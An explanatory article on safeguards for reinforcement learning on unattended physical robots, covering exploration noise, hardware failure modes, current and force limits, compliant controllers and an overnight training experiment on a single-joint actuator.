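# Safety mechanisms for reinforcement learning on unattended physical robots

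## Why is it risky to leave a robot alone while it learns?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries an action, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) review their own work with physical robots that learned this way to walk, open doors and grasp unfamiliar objects. A robot learning this way has to carry out thousands of actions whose effects nobody has worked out beforehand, and its motors and gears can break. So a person usually stands beside the robot, stops it when something goes wrong and resets the scene for the next attempt. In unattended training, nobody is at the robot, though someone may be watching from elsewhere, so hardware and software have to do that person's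 work.

### One joint and one motor

A single joint can show how the learning works. An electric motor swings an arm with a weight at its end, and the task is to make the arm push with a force that follows a set pattern. Many times a second, sensors measure the arm's angle, speed and force, which together form the *observation*. A rule turns the observation into an *action*, which here is a command that sets the motor's electric current. The current determines how hard the motor pushes, because a motor's torque (its twisting effort) is roughly proportional to the current. After each action, a formula computes the *reward*, a number that rises as the measured force gets closer to the target. One attempt, lasting perhaps a minute, is an *episode*. Between episodes, a *reset* returns the robot and its surroundings to a state from which the next attempt can start. Gravity resets a hanging arm,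 but an object that a robot has knocked onto the floor has to be put back.

The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, nowadays usually a neural network. The algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers so as to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. This sum doesn't include the condition of the gearbox. An action that grinds down the gears lowers the sum only if an engineer has written a penalty for it into the reward, or once the damage is bad enough to impair performance.

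A robot that always repeated its policy's preferred action would never find a better one, so it must also try other actions to learn what they do. This is called *exploration*, and the usual method is to add random noise to the command.

### Why the first commands are close to random

Soft Actor-Critic, a learning algorithm in wide use on robots, computes each command as

aₜ = tanh(μ + σεₜ)

The network outputs μ, the central value for the current observation, and σ, the spread around it. The term εₜ is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The function tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to +1, whose ends stand for full effort in opposite directions. Before training, μ is not a useful guide to action. *Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026) treats the untrained policy as μ = 0 and σ = 1, so only the noise determines the robot's actions.

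The algorithm draws each random number independently, so half of all steps reverse the direction of the motor's effort. At a hundred commands a second, the motor receives about fifty reversals every second. About a third of the commands also exceed three quarters of the maximum effort.

Noise of this kind, called white noise, shakes the robot a lot without moving it very far. When López and Cruz drove a simulated arm with noise alone, white noise moved the gripper at most 24.5 cm from its starting point, averaged over 100 short episodes. With "red" noise, in which successive values are similar, so the command drifts instead of jumping, the gripper travelled 61.4 cm and the commands were 19 times less jerky. But slowly drifting noise can also push a robot into the edges of its workspace. Because the arm was simulated, these results don't measure wear on real motors.

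In 2020, *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* reported that independent exploration noise caused shaky motion on three real robots, and warned that such motion can damage motors and hasten wear. Its remedy was to tie the noise to the robot's state, so that the same state always produces the same disturbance within an episode. López and Cruz later compared a version of this method with white noise on four simulated tasks. It cut jerk by more than half, but the policies learned less efficiently. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) shortened the initial phase of purely random commands on a small four-legged robot from 5,000 steps to 2,000, about four minutes, partly to protect the robot.

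### How the hardware breaks

Some damage happens in milliseconds and some takes half an hour to build up, which matters a good deal when nobody is watching.

Hitting an end stop can damage a robot quickly. Most joints have a mechanical stop at each end of their range. An arm that hits one at speed halts within a tiny distance, so the force is large, and part of it travels back through the gears. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), a post by robotics researchers, warns that random exploration can violate limits of this sort and that such violations often end in a major system failure. Legged robots face a similar risk when they fall. Some actuators contain a spring that softens the impact before it reaches the gears.

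A robot's motors overheat slowly, so a harmful way of moving looks harmless for a long time. The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current, and therefore of the torque, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. A compact housing releases that heat slowly. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) modelled this for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*. Ten extra watts of heat in one motor raise its temperature by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but would eventually raise it by some twenty degrees if sustained. The Go2's cut-off is about 86 °C, and one walking with a 5 kg load under an already trained policy shut down after 19 minutes.

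A motor that pushes against something immovable does no mechanical work, so all its power turns to heat. Lupu and colleagues deliberately stalled their robot's joints under a heavy load, and a knee motor on the cheaper of their two versions reached its 72 °C cut-off after about 30 minutes. Such cut-offs protect the motor, though *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) notes that sustained overheating may still damage the hardware. The cut-offs also interrupt training, and a legged robot may fall when its motors shut off.

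Early in training, the policy's random commands make the whole robot vibrate, because each reversal of current reverses the torque. Sambhus, Gokce and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Force Control*, identify this vibration as a danger of the untrained policy, which switches abruptly between high currents. Vibration can also cause faults in parts that don't move. Lupu and colleagues found that very brief losses of communication with the motors interrupted long training runs. An oscilloscope showed that each loss coincided with a dip in the supply voltage. They traced the dips to the power plug, which they suspect was losing contact as the robot shook, and fixed the problem by wiring the supply directly to the board.

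Gears fail because a few teeth carry all the torque across a small contact area. Too much torque at once can break a tooth, and smaller overloads wear it down. Most gear trains also have some *backlash*, or free play between the teeth, so each time the gears reverse, a tooth crosses the gap unloaded and knocks against the next. Lupu and colleagues found worn plastic gears and cracked leg housings while developing their robot. In one trial a leg broke off, possibly because a screw was missing. Because someone was there, they could repair it within ten minutes and carry on.

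The last risk is damage to whatever the robot is holding or touching. A gripper commanded to close to a certain width will generally press harder on any object in the way until it reaches that width. Ibarz and colleagues point out that this is difficult to prevent with geometry alone. A program can reject any motion that would run the arm into the table because it has a model of the table, but it usually has no model of the loose objects the robot is supposed to handle. For those, they suggest a force sensor at the wrist that halts the motion on impact.

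### Why anyone trains on hardware

A simulated robot cannot break, runs far faster than real time and resets instantly, so most research on reinforcement learning uses simulators. Policies trained in them often work on real machines. Ibarz and colleagues got a four-legged robot to walk with a policy trained without any data from the robot, once they had modelled its motors and delays accurately. In their experience, simulators of legged robots most often got those two things wrong.

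Some machines can't be modelled this way. Friction can hold a part still until the push is strong enough, and then the part jumps. Belts and gears slip, and messages between the computer and the motor arrive late. Sambhus and colleagues found all of these effects in a single actuator. Their measurements showed more complicated behaviour than the standard model of such a device describes, and they chose to let the policy learn from the real effects instead of trying to model them.

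A learning algorithm can also exploit errors in the simulator to earn high rewards. Some of Lupu and colleagues' early policies did this by jittering the robot's feet at high speed, which slid the simulated body forward, but the real robot could not reproduce the motion. After they corrected the simulator, a set of policies trained in it all walked in the right direction on the real robot. However, the policy that performed best in simulation ranked only sixth on the robot, which makes it harder to choose a policy without testing it on the hardware.

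Wear is even harder to simulate. The same robot gradually wore holes in its feet. As it walked, it also ground fine dust off the fibreboard floor, which changed the friction. Ibarz and colleagues saw a grasping policy's success rate fall by 5 percentage points within 800 grasps as the gripper's fingers degraded.

Many projects train partly in simulation and partly on real robots. Ibarz and colleagues cite a 2019 grasping policy that succeeded 70% of the time after training in simulation alone and 91% after a further 5,000 grasps on real robots. Reaching that level had earlier taken more than 500,000 real grasps. More recently, Lupu and colleagues had their robot learn to walk from scratch in about an hour on the hardware. Training on hardware now takes much less time, but someone still has to keep the robot from being damaged during it.

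### The person beside the robot

Ibarz and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most robot-learning experiments until then had used one robot, closely watched by one operator. Learning from camera images takes a lot of data, and a person can supervise for only so many hours. They therefore required a learning robot to have *persistence*, the ability to keep collecting data and training with minimal human intervention. A persistent robot must avoid damaging itself and must keep its surroundings in a condition where it can try the task again.

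The amount of data a robot collects can depend heavily on how easily the experiment is reset between trials. In one experiment, a person returned a hockey puck to its place after every shot. In another, someone carried a legged robot back to the start each time it reached the end of a five-metre track. Both experiments stopped when the people doing this began to feel back pain, with a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 trials. Grasping objects from a bin was much easier to reset, because raised sides kept the objects within reach and the robot only had to open its gripper above the bin. One operator could look after seven robots running around the clock, and some projects of this type gathered millions of trials.

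Papers from 2026 make much the same complaint about human supervision. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the operator's fatigue, uneven reaction times and the cost of labour for every hour of training. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) adds that each robot needs its own supervisor, whose corrections become slower and less accurate with fatigue. Both groups propose an automated supervisor, so they have a reason to emphasise these problems. Their own tasks were also short. Liu and colleagues' robot learned to insert a USB plug in 8 minutes and to hang up a spoon in 35, and a person can supervise for that long. Supervision becomes a serious burden when runs last many hours or there are many robots.

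### The safeguards, in the order in which they act

A *safeguard* is any mechanism outside the policy that limits, replaces or halts its commands. No single safeguard prevents every kind of damage. For example, a current limit does not stop an arm from drifting slowly into its end stop, and a position limit does not prevent overheating. Engineers therefore combine several independent safeguards so that a bad policy cannot damage the machine. Training with this combination in place is called *protected learning*. The table is based on the setup Sambhus and colleagues used to train their actuator for 12 hours overnight with no operator present.

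| Safeguard | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Command limit | On every command | Cuts the command off at a fixed maximum, whatever the policy outputs (*saturation*) |
| Position bound | When the joint leaves the *learning boundary*, the inner range in which the policy commands freely | Suspends the policy's control of the motor |
| Recovery command | Immediately after that crossing | Replaces the policy's action with a fixed or separately designed one that brings the robot back inside |
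| Automatic stop | When position or force passes the *stop limit*, the outer bound | Shuts off all motor commands, which also halts the training |
| Power cut | When someone operates the emergency switch | Disconnects the motor from its supply, even if the software has failed |
| Remote person | When someone watching by video notices a fault that the other safeguards missed | Shuts the system down from a distance |

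## How did one robot train overnight with nobody present?

In 2023, Sambhus and colleagues, a robotics group at Virginia Tech, published an overnight experiment in which they trained a policy from scratch on a rig with one motor and one joint. Training took about 21 hours, including the 12 hours without an operator. Because the rig had only one joint to protect, it's fairly easy to see what each safeguard did and why it was there.

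### The rig

The rig is a pendulum, an arm 0.3 m long with a 22.6 kg weight at its end. A motor turns a belt, which turns a ball screw, a threaded shaft that converts rotation into a straight push or pull. One end of this assembly moves the pendulum, and the other sits on a flexible beam that acts as a spring.

A *series elastic actuator* is a motor that works through a spring. The spring protects the gears but introduces oscillations and makes accurate motion harder (Mehta and Losey, 2025, *Combining Performance and Passivity in Linear Control of Series Elastic Actuators*).

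A force sensor measures how hard the actuator pushes on the arm, and an encoder measures the arm's angle. A desktop PC runs the policy and the learning algorithm, while a small circuit board next to the rig reads the sensors and passes commands to the motor. Herron, Fuge and colleagues (2023), from the same laboratory, had described this board a few months earlier in *Design and Validation of a Low-Level Controller for Hierarchically Controlled Exoskeletons* and tested it on a similar pendulum with a 10 kg weight. The board read its sensors 1,000 times a second and exchanged data with the PC 400 times a second.

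Sambhus and colleagues chose a heavy weight so that the actuator could produce larger forces while the arm stayed within a small angle of the bottom of its swing. This small range of motion made the rig easier to protect.

### What the policy had to learn

The task was to make the measured force follow a smooth wave that peaked at 50 N in each direction. A program picked a random frequency between 0.05 and 0.35 Hz at the start of each one-minute episode, so one full wave took about 3 to 20 seconds.

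The policy ran 100 times a second. Its observation consisted of five numbers: the arm's angle, speed and acceleration, the measured force, and the force wanted at that moment. Its action was a single number, the motor current. The reward at each step was

rₜ = −(Fᵈₜ − Fₜ)² / 10⁶

where Fᵈₜ is the wanted force and Fₜ the measured one, both in newtons. Dividing by a million kept the total for an episode between −30 and 0. Without the division, policies lost what they had already learned.

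This reward included no penalty for vibration, high current or swinging the arm to the edge of its range, so only the safeguards protected the machine.

The robot learned using *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO). After each batch of experience, PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than a second network had predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. It also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update, which limits the damage a single misleading batch can do to the policy. Sambhus and colleagues picked PPO because it works reliably across many settings. That matters more on hardware than in a simulator, because each failed attempt at choosing the settings uses up hours of machine time.

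### The current cap and the six safeguards

The policy could command at most 0.75 A in either direction. Around this cap, the team built six further safeguards.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it does | Does learning continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current cap | A command beyond ±0.75 A | Cuts the command off at 0.75 A | Yes |
| Learning boundary | An angle beyond ±0.25 rad (14°) | Replaces the policy's command with a constant current that pushes the arm back towards the bottom | Yes |
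| Stop limits | An angle beyond ±0.35 rad (20°), or a force beyond ±1,700 N | Shut off all motor commands | No |
| Supply limit | A current that would exceed ±1.5 A | Holds the current at 1.5 A | Yes |
| Emergency switch | A person at the rig | Disconnects the motor from its power source | No |
| Video feed | Always on while in use | Lets someone elsewhere watch the rig | Yes |
| Remote shutoff | A person with a phone app | Shuts the system down | Not until someone restarts it |

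The current cap helped keep the pendulum within its safe range and limited vibration early in training. It was low for this hardware, at about a fifth of the 3.68 A that Herron and colleagues say the motors in these actuators can carry continuously. Because heat grows with the square of the current, a motor held at the cap all night would produce about 4% of the heat it produces at its rated current. This may be why none of the safeguards measured temperature. The low cap also meant that the policy could train only on slow force patterns.

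A constant opposing current was a more dependable way to bring the arm back from the learning boundary than switching the motor off would have been. When Herron and colleagues cut the current on their lighter pendulum, friction in the ball screw slowed the arm's return and held it slightly off centre. The opposing current needs some tuning, because a badly chosen strength can make the arm oscillate rapidly at the boundary.

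The stop limits began 6° beyond the learning boundary, which is about 3 cm of travel for the weight. The circuit board enforced them, so they didn't depend on the PC that ran the policy. In the version that Herron and colleagues describe, the board sends the motor a zero command as soon as the measured angle or force is too high. This is safe because gravity then pulls the pendulum towards the bottom. However, a stop would have ended the night's training, because nobody was there to restart it. The learning boundary made such stops less likely by turning the arm around before it reached the limits.

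The 1,700 N force limit was 34 times the 50 N that the policy was supposed to produce, but it makes more sense given the actuator's strength. *Design of Linear Series Elastic Actuators for a Humanoid Robot* (2015), a Virginia Tech thesis on an actuator of the same type, gives a peak force of 2,225 N. The limit therefore allowed very poor force control but stopped the machine before it reached forces of that size.

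The supply limit was twice the policy's own cap, so it would take effect only if the cap failed, for example through a programming error. Someone had to be in the room to use the emergency switch.

The video feed and the remote shutoff were for faults such as a slipped encoder giving the wrong angle. Someone then had to cut the power, recalibrate the encoder and restart training. Sambhus and colleagues used the video mainly in the early phases. Later, overnight protection probably came from the parts that worked without a person: the current cap, the learning boundary, the stop limits and the supply limit.

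### Twenty-one hours of training

The full run lasted about 1,250 episodes. Sambhus and colleagues compared the policy at three points, using a 0.1 Hz target wave each time. After 18 minutes, the force already rose and fell in time with the target, but it overshot by up to 250%. After 479 minutes, or about eight hours, the largest overshoot had fallen to 50% of the target's height. After 1,253 minutes, large overshoots were much rarer than at the start.

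Between minute 18 and minute 1,253, the mean absolute error (the average gap between wanted and measured force) fell by 25 N, or 63%, which implies a drop from about 40 N to about 15 N. An idle motor with the arm hanging still would have an average error of about 32 N on this task. So the policy was still doing worse than an idle motor after 18 minutes, but by the end its error was about half the idle motor's. An average error of 15 N is still large for a wave that peaks at 50 N.

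Most of the improvement came in the first eight hours, when the error fell by about 60%. The remaining 13 hours reduced it by only another newton or so. Few people would supervise a robot for 13 hours to gain so little, but those hours take far less human effort when the robot can run alone.

With the usual constant learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the network, a few policies got worse instead of better. The team solved this by lowering the rate steadily from the first episode. Waiting 500 episodes before lowering it made the results worse again. The team could usually tell within the first 90 minutes how a run would end. They abandoned a run if, by then, the force wasn't roughly following the target or the policy's actions were becoming steadily more random. An operator can make this check before going home, so a whole night is less likely to be wasted on a failing run.

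The failed runs are good evidence for the safeguards because in some of them the reward fell for more than six hours, yet the arm never reached a stop limit. Sambhus and colleagues also report that the policy was never unstable during training, which they attribute partly to the learning boundary.

The team did not train without the learning boundary or with a higher current cap for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The stop limits never acted during training, so the overnight run did not test them. But Herron and colleagues call the board's automatic stop crucial for keeping the hardware safe while they developed and tested it.

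### Comparison with a hand-tuned controller

An engineer who wanted this actuator to follow a force would normally start with a *PID controller*, a fixed formula that computes the command from the error e, which here is the wanted force minus the measured force:

u = K_p·e + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt

The proportional term (P) reacts to the present error. The integral term (I) adds up past errors, so a small error that persists eventually produces a strong correction. The derivative term (D) reacts to how fast the error is changing. The three constants K_p, K_i and K_d are called gains, and an engineer usually finds them by trial and error on the machine.

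Sambhus and colleagues spent more than ten hours tuning the controller. Many settings made the system unstable, even with the same current limits as the policy. When they adjusted the proportional gain, the controller often either followed the target badly or shook the rig violently, with forces above 1,500 N, which is 30 times the target and not far below the stop limit. Limiting the current evidently did not keep the force low on its own, which is a good reason to limit force separately.

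The integral term caused a different problem. The ball screw tends to stick before it moves, and the integral term kept the actuator moving even when the desired force was constant. The team eventually got stable behaviour by filtering out changes in the error signal faster than about 1 Hz. They also set the derivative gain to zero because the derivative term made no difference.

They then gave both controllers a 50 N target whose frequency rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.35 Hz. Their errors were similar up to about 0.15 Hz, but above that the PID controller's error grew considerably faster than the policy's. The team attributes this to the filter, which kept the PID controller stable but slowed its response. At the lowest frequencies, both moved in stops and starts because of friction in the screw. The policy could also follow waves of 0.035 Hz and 0.5 Hz, slightly outside the range it had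 trained on.

The policy beat a basic controller on the faster half of the test. A stronger comparison would have been a controller with a *disturbance observer*, which uses a model of the actuator to estimate and cancel effects such as friction, but the team left that for later work. The ten hours of tuning also can't be compared directly with the 21 hours of training, because the team needed several training runs to find a good learning rate. Learning used more machine time in total, but much of it needed nobody in the room, whereas an engineer has to be there to tune a PID controller by hand.

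### What one joint can and cannot show

The experiment shows that an initially random policy can train on real hardware overnight without an operator, using safety limits simple enough to write in a few lines. It doesn't show that the same limits would protect a more complicated robot, because a pendulum is unusually easy to protect. It hangs safely when the motor switches off, whereas a walking robot would fall. It also resets itself between episodes. Its position is a single angle, so the direction back from a limit is always clear, whereas an arm with several joints can hit itself or a table even while every joint is within its range.

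Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, also trained a force policy on a single actuator, a hydraulic cylinder pushing against a spring. They gave their policy less freedom than the Virginia Tech team gave theirs. It started from a version trained in simulation and could only adjust the gains of an existing controller, within fixed ranges. A filter checked each command and made the smallest correction that its model predicted would keep the force error shrinking.

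At 1, 1.5 and 2 Hz, the policy trained on hardware tracked 300 N waves more accurately than one trained only in simulation, but it was slightly less accurate at 0.5 Hz. The filter could not prevent instability when the gains were very high, so the team had to lower the maximum gains. Maitan and colleagues write that safe training directly on real robots is still rare.

One night is also too short to show much about wear. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Its robot uses three small motors to move the joystick of an Atari games console while a camera films the screen. It learned six games, with four or five runs for each, and ran for about 145 hours in total without human intervention. Each run lasted only five or six hours, but the team has also kept its robots running for weeks. Nothing had to be put back after a lost game, and the policy could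 do very little damage because it could only choose among 18 preset joystick positions and never set a motor's current itself.

Even so, parts kept failing until the team improved the design. Screws worked loose, the plastic gears inside the motors wore out, and a plastic coupling broke. Then the joystick wore out, although people play with the same model for years. Javed and colleagues traced this to the motors' built-in PID controllers, whose high proportional gain made every movement jerky. They lowered that gain and raised the integral gain, which smoothed the motion. But now, whenever something held a motor back, the error accumulated and the current rose until the motor locked up and needed a manual restart.

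A program constantly checked each motor's current. If the current passed a threshold, the program made the motor's present position its new target and switched off its torque for a thousandth of a second, and then training continued. With this program running, the robot used the same joystick for weeks without significant wear.

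## What do limits on current, torque and force protect?

The current in an electric motor determines how hard the motor pushes and how quickly it heats up, so a limit on current guards against both overload and overheating. Setting this limit often takes only one line of code or one setting on a device. But some damage can occur with very little current, or result from how the current changes, and preventing it takes other measures.

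### Current, torque and heat

For most robot motors, two formulas are accurate enough:

τ = k·i

P = R·i²

τ is the torque, i is the current and k is a constant of the motor. P is the heat the windings produce each second, and R is their electrical resistance. Halving the current halves the torque but cuts the heat to a quarter.

Suppose a motor produces 0.05 N·m of torque per ampere and turns an arm 0.5 m long through gears with a ratio of 20 to 1. With the current limited to 2 A, the motor's torque can't exceed 0.1 N·m. The gears multiply this to 2 N·m, so the tip of the arm can press steadily with at most 4 N, ignoring friction.

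The gears also affect how well the current reflects the force on the arm. *TriFinger* (Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot with three fingers and nine motors that uses low gear ratios. A push on a fingertip passes through to the motors, so the current shows how hard the finger is pressing. High-ratio gears absorb much of such a push, so a blow can break their teeth while the motor's current stays well within its limit.

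A limit can also be too low. An arm sinks if its torque limit is below what it needs to hold up its own weight.

### Where to put the limit

The usual way to apply a limit is saturation, which cuts the command off at a fixed maximum:

u = max(−u_max, min(a, u_max))

Here a is the current the policy commands, and u is the current the motor receives. A limit of 2 A reduces a command of 5 A to 2 A and leaves a command of −0.3 A unchanged.

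An engineer can put this limit in the program that runs the policy, in the motor drive (the electronics that regulate the motor's current) or in the power supply. Each placement protects against different faults.

| Place of the limit | If the training program has a bug or crashes | If the network fails | If someone enters a wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy output | The limit may fail along with the program | The limit has no effect on a motor that keeps following the last command it received | A wrong scale factor raises or removes the limit |
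| Motor drive | The limit still holds | The limit still holds, but the motor may keep pushing unless the drive has a timeout | The drive corrects for a mistake in the policy's limit, but not in its own |
| Power supply | The limit still holds, even if the drive's software also fails | The limit still holds, but the motor may keep pushing | The supply corrects for mistakes in both of the other limits, but not in its own |

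The overnight rig at Virginia Tech capped the policy's current at 0.75 A and had a backup limit of 1.5 A. Two limits like these work best when they are calculated separately, because copying one wrong number into both places makes both ineffective.

A current limit in the power supply is dependable, but it controls the current in each motor only imprecisely. Most drives switch the supply voltage on and off rapidly, so when a motor turns slowly, the current in its windings can be several times what the drive draws from the supply. If one supply feeds several motors, the limit applies to their total current, and a single motor may draw most of it.

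Wüthrich and colleagues put their safety checks in a separate program between the policy and the motor drives. Every command has to pass through it, so the checks still work if the user's code malfunctions. The program also records both the commanded and the executed action, because the two differ whenever a check changes a command.

### What a limited current can still damage

A limit on current doesn't stop a joint from drifting into its end stop, and it doesn't limit speed. Under a constant torque, a joint with little friction keeps accelerating, and the energy it gains equals the torque times the angle it turns through. The arm in the example gains 2 joules if its motor pushes with 2 N·m through one radian (57°). If the tip then hits something that stops it within 5 mm, the average force of the impact is about 400 N, a hundred times the force the arm can press with at rest. The impact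 is worse if the arm accelerates through a larger angle first or if the obstacle is harder.

Oscillation can build up energy in the same way, through many small pushes timed with the motion. This is probably how a badly tuned controller on the Virginia Tech rig produced forces above 1,500 N despite limits on current.

Rapid changes in force can damage a machine even when the forces stay small. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* describes an example from 2020 involving the neck of a humanoid robot called David, an elastic column that four tendons pull into position. The policy sent 30 commands a second. Each command could change the force in a tendon by at most 5 N, and the software kept every tendon's force between 10 and 40 N. The team still had to stop their first training run early because the rapid changes were damaging the tendons, and friction against the bearings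 would eventually have broken them.

### Smoother exploration noise

The team's solution was to tie the exploration noise to the robot's state, instead of adding a new random number at every step. Their method computes the command as

a = μ(s) + θ·z(s)

Here s is the robot's observed state, and μ(s) is the policy's preferred action. The features z(s) are numbers that the policy's network computes from the state just before its final output, and θ is a set of random weights. The algorithm draws new weights every n steps. Between draws, the noise depends only on the state, so it changes gradually as long as the robot moves gradually.

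The choice of n is a compromise. With n = 1, the commands are about as shaky as with ordinary noise. If the weights stay the same throughout a long episode, the motion is smooth but the robot tries too few different things.

The team measured jerkiness on a scale from 0, for a constant command, to 100, for a command that jumps from one extreme to the other at every step. They tested the method on four simulated walking robots. With n = 8, commands during training were 15 to 33% less jerky than with ordinary noise, and rewards were about as high or higher. With n = 64, commands were 27 to 44% less jerky, but one robot earned a somewhat lower reward.

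The team then trained one policy on David's neck for two hours with the smoother noise and, for comparison, another for two hours with ordinary noise filtered to remove changes faster than about 2 Hz. Both policies brought the neck to within about 3 mm of its target position on average, but the one trained with filtered noise moved it almost twice as jerkily. Jerkiness is only a stand-in for wear, so these figures can't be used to calculate how much longer the tendons would last.

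Smooth noise also does not stop a policy from switching rapidly if it has learned to do so, and the team therefore added a term to the reward that slightly penalizes abrupt changes in action. Both measures work through the learning algorithm, so unlike a current limit, they offer no protection if that algorithm has a bug.

### Controllers that behave like springs

Many policies command positions instead of currents, and a separate controller works out the torques. A stiff position controller is dangerous when something is in the way, because it pushes very hard even if the arm is only slightly short of its target. A *compliant* controller pulls the arm towards the target as a spring would:

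F = K(x_target − x) − D·v

K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, x is the position of the robot's hand, v is its speed, and D sets how strongly the controller damps the motion. With a stiffness of 200 N/m, a target 5 cm below a tabletop makes the hand press on the table with 10 N. A policy could still command a target half a metre below the tabletop, which would raise the force to 100 N, so engineers usually cap the spring's force as well.

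In *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023) trained a Franka Panda, a commercial arm with seven joints, behind a controller of this kind. They capped the force at the hand and added an opposing torque whenever a joint neared the end of its range. The controller ran on a small computer separate from the one that ran the policy. The arm learned to reach for a coloured patch in about 25 minutes, to reach for a block in 1 hour 40 minutes and to open a drawer in 2 hours 30 minutes.

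The cap applied only at the hand, so it couldn't stop the arm from hitting itself. The arm's built-in software handled those collisions, and training sometimes paused for error recovery. Zhao and colleagues didn't train with a stiff controller for comparison, so their results can't show how much damage the compliant one prevented.

A gripper can use the same principle. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) built eight two-armed stations where AI programs write and improve the robots' training code. The robots work unattended, plugging pins into holes, seating graphics processors in their sockets and cutting zip ties. Each gripper closes until it reaches a torque limit, rather than to a set width, and then holds the object with the resulting force.

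If a grasp or an insertion goes wrong, the gripper's motor stalls at its limit instead of pushing until something breaks. Xiao and colleagues call this essential for unattended operation, but they are explaining their design, not reporting a test result. The other six joints of each arm follow commanded positions, so the gripper's limit doesn't directly control how hard the arm pushes. It probably limits that force indirectly, because a jammed pin will slip between the fingers once the arm pushes harder than they can grip.

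A stalled motor keeps heating up, so a stall is safe only if the torque limit is low enough for the motor to hold that torque indefinitely, or if the program soon stops the attempt and opens the gripper.

### Scaling all the torques together

Saturation works less well on an arm with several joints, because if one joint reaches its limit and the others don't, the force at the hand changes direction as well as size, and the arm stops behaving like the intended spring. *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar and Prakash, 2025) avoids this with a *governor*, a program that reduces the stiffness and damping of the whole arm until every joint is within its limit.

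The governor splits each joint's torque into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + β·τ₁

The part τ₀ includes the torque needed to hold the arm up, and the governor does not change it. The part τ₁ comes from the adjustable stiffness and damping. The governor multiplies τ₁ by β, the largest value between 0 and 1 that keeps every joint within its limit. For example, if a wrist joint has a limit of 6 N·m, with τ₀ = 2 and τ₁ = 8, then β can be at most (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The governor applies the lowest such value among the joints to the whole arm, which then acts like a softer spring.

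Kumar and Prakash's policies change the stiffness during a movement, and some patterns of change can make an arm oscillate more and more. They rule this out with a mathematical condition that Kronander and Billard published in 2016. Kumar and Prakash show that an arm meeting this condition still does so after the governor has softened it. When they lifted the condition for part of a simulated movement, the policy's score kept improving while its stiffness grew without limit and the arm began to oscillate, so the reward did not reflect the danger.

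To test the governor on a real Franka arm, they halved the arm's torque limits in software, to 43.5 N·m for four of the joints and 6 N·m for the other three. They ran five different movements with and without the governor. At least one joint reached its limit in three of the five movements without the governor, and no joint reached its limit when the governor was on.

All learning took place in a simulator, and only finished policies ran on the real arm. The test therefore doesn't show how well the governor would protect an arm from an untrained policy. The stability condition also covers only free movement, not contact with objects, which is where a learning robot most needs protection. If τ₀ alone exceeds a joint's limit, for example because the arm is holding something heavy, no value of β will help.

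### Robots that are hard to break

Another approach is to build a robot that can survive bad commands. Wüthrich and colleagues did this in 2020 with a three-fingered robot that costs about $5,000. When a finger hits something, its low-ratio gears let the impact push the joints back, and a soft fingertip absorbs some of the force. They compare it with a similar robot, the D'Claw, which costs about $3,500 but is easier to damage because pushing its joints back takes substantial force.

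This design makes the fingers weaker. Halving the gear ratio doubles the current a motor needs to produce the same force at the fingertip, which quadruples the heat it generates. The fingers can move objects quickly only if the objects weigh no more than a few hundred grams.

A sturdier version of the robot was later used for a robotics competition. *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023) describes seven of these robots, which were designed to run around the clock without supervision and which people could operate remotely. Although the robots were sturdier, the software still limited the torque and position of every joint.

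Some robots use artificial muscles instead of motors. *Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch using Muscular Robots* (2020) applied reinforcement learning to such an arm. A common type of artificial muscle is a rubber tube in a braided sleeve, which gets shorter and thicker as compressed air fills it. The air cushions impacts, and its pressure limits how hard the muscle can pull. This is useful for table tennis, which would be impossible under a strict speed limit because the arm has to swing fast. However, these muscles are hard to control precisely because their length depends on the load and their recent movements as well as on the air pressure.

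More recent robots combine ordinary motors with soft moving parts. In *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection*, Chin, Majidi and Gupta (2024) used three flexible plastic fingers, each driven by two motors, to turn a knob. If the force on a finger gets too high, its base rocks backwards. The policy could choose only from six ready-made sweeping motions, which also made damage less likely.

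The robot ran for just over a week, with only two hours of planned cooling breaks, before its first breakage, when one finger failed at a hinge and pushed itself out of its housing. The repair was quick because the finger is a simple printed part and the expensive motors were unharmed. Such a part acts like an electrical fuse, protecting more valuable parts by failing first.

Chin and colleagues also tried fingers made of much softer silicone. Policies trained and tested on silicone fingers did worst of all the combinations, while those trained and tested on the stiffer plastic did best. The silicone bent along its whole length, so the same motor command could leave the finger in many different shapes, which made the command's effects harder to learn.

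Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot*, damaged their robot on purpose. It has a flat platform on six flexible printed struts, which lengthen or shorten when motors twist them. The policy had to tilt the platform to keep a sliding puck at its centre, and training took 16 minutes. Halfway through, the team cut through three struts with bolt cutters and let training continue. In separate runs, they overextended three struts to the point of buckling. Across five runs per condition, the final results were nearly the same as with an undamaged robot.

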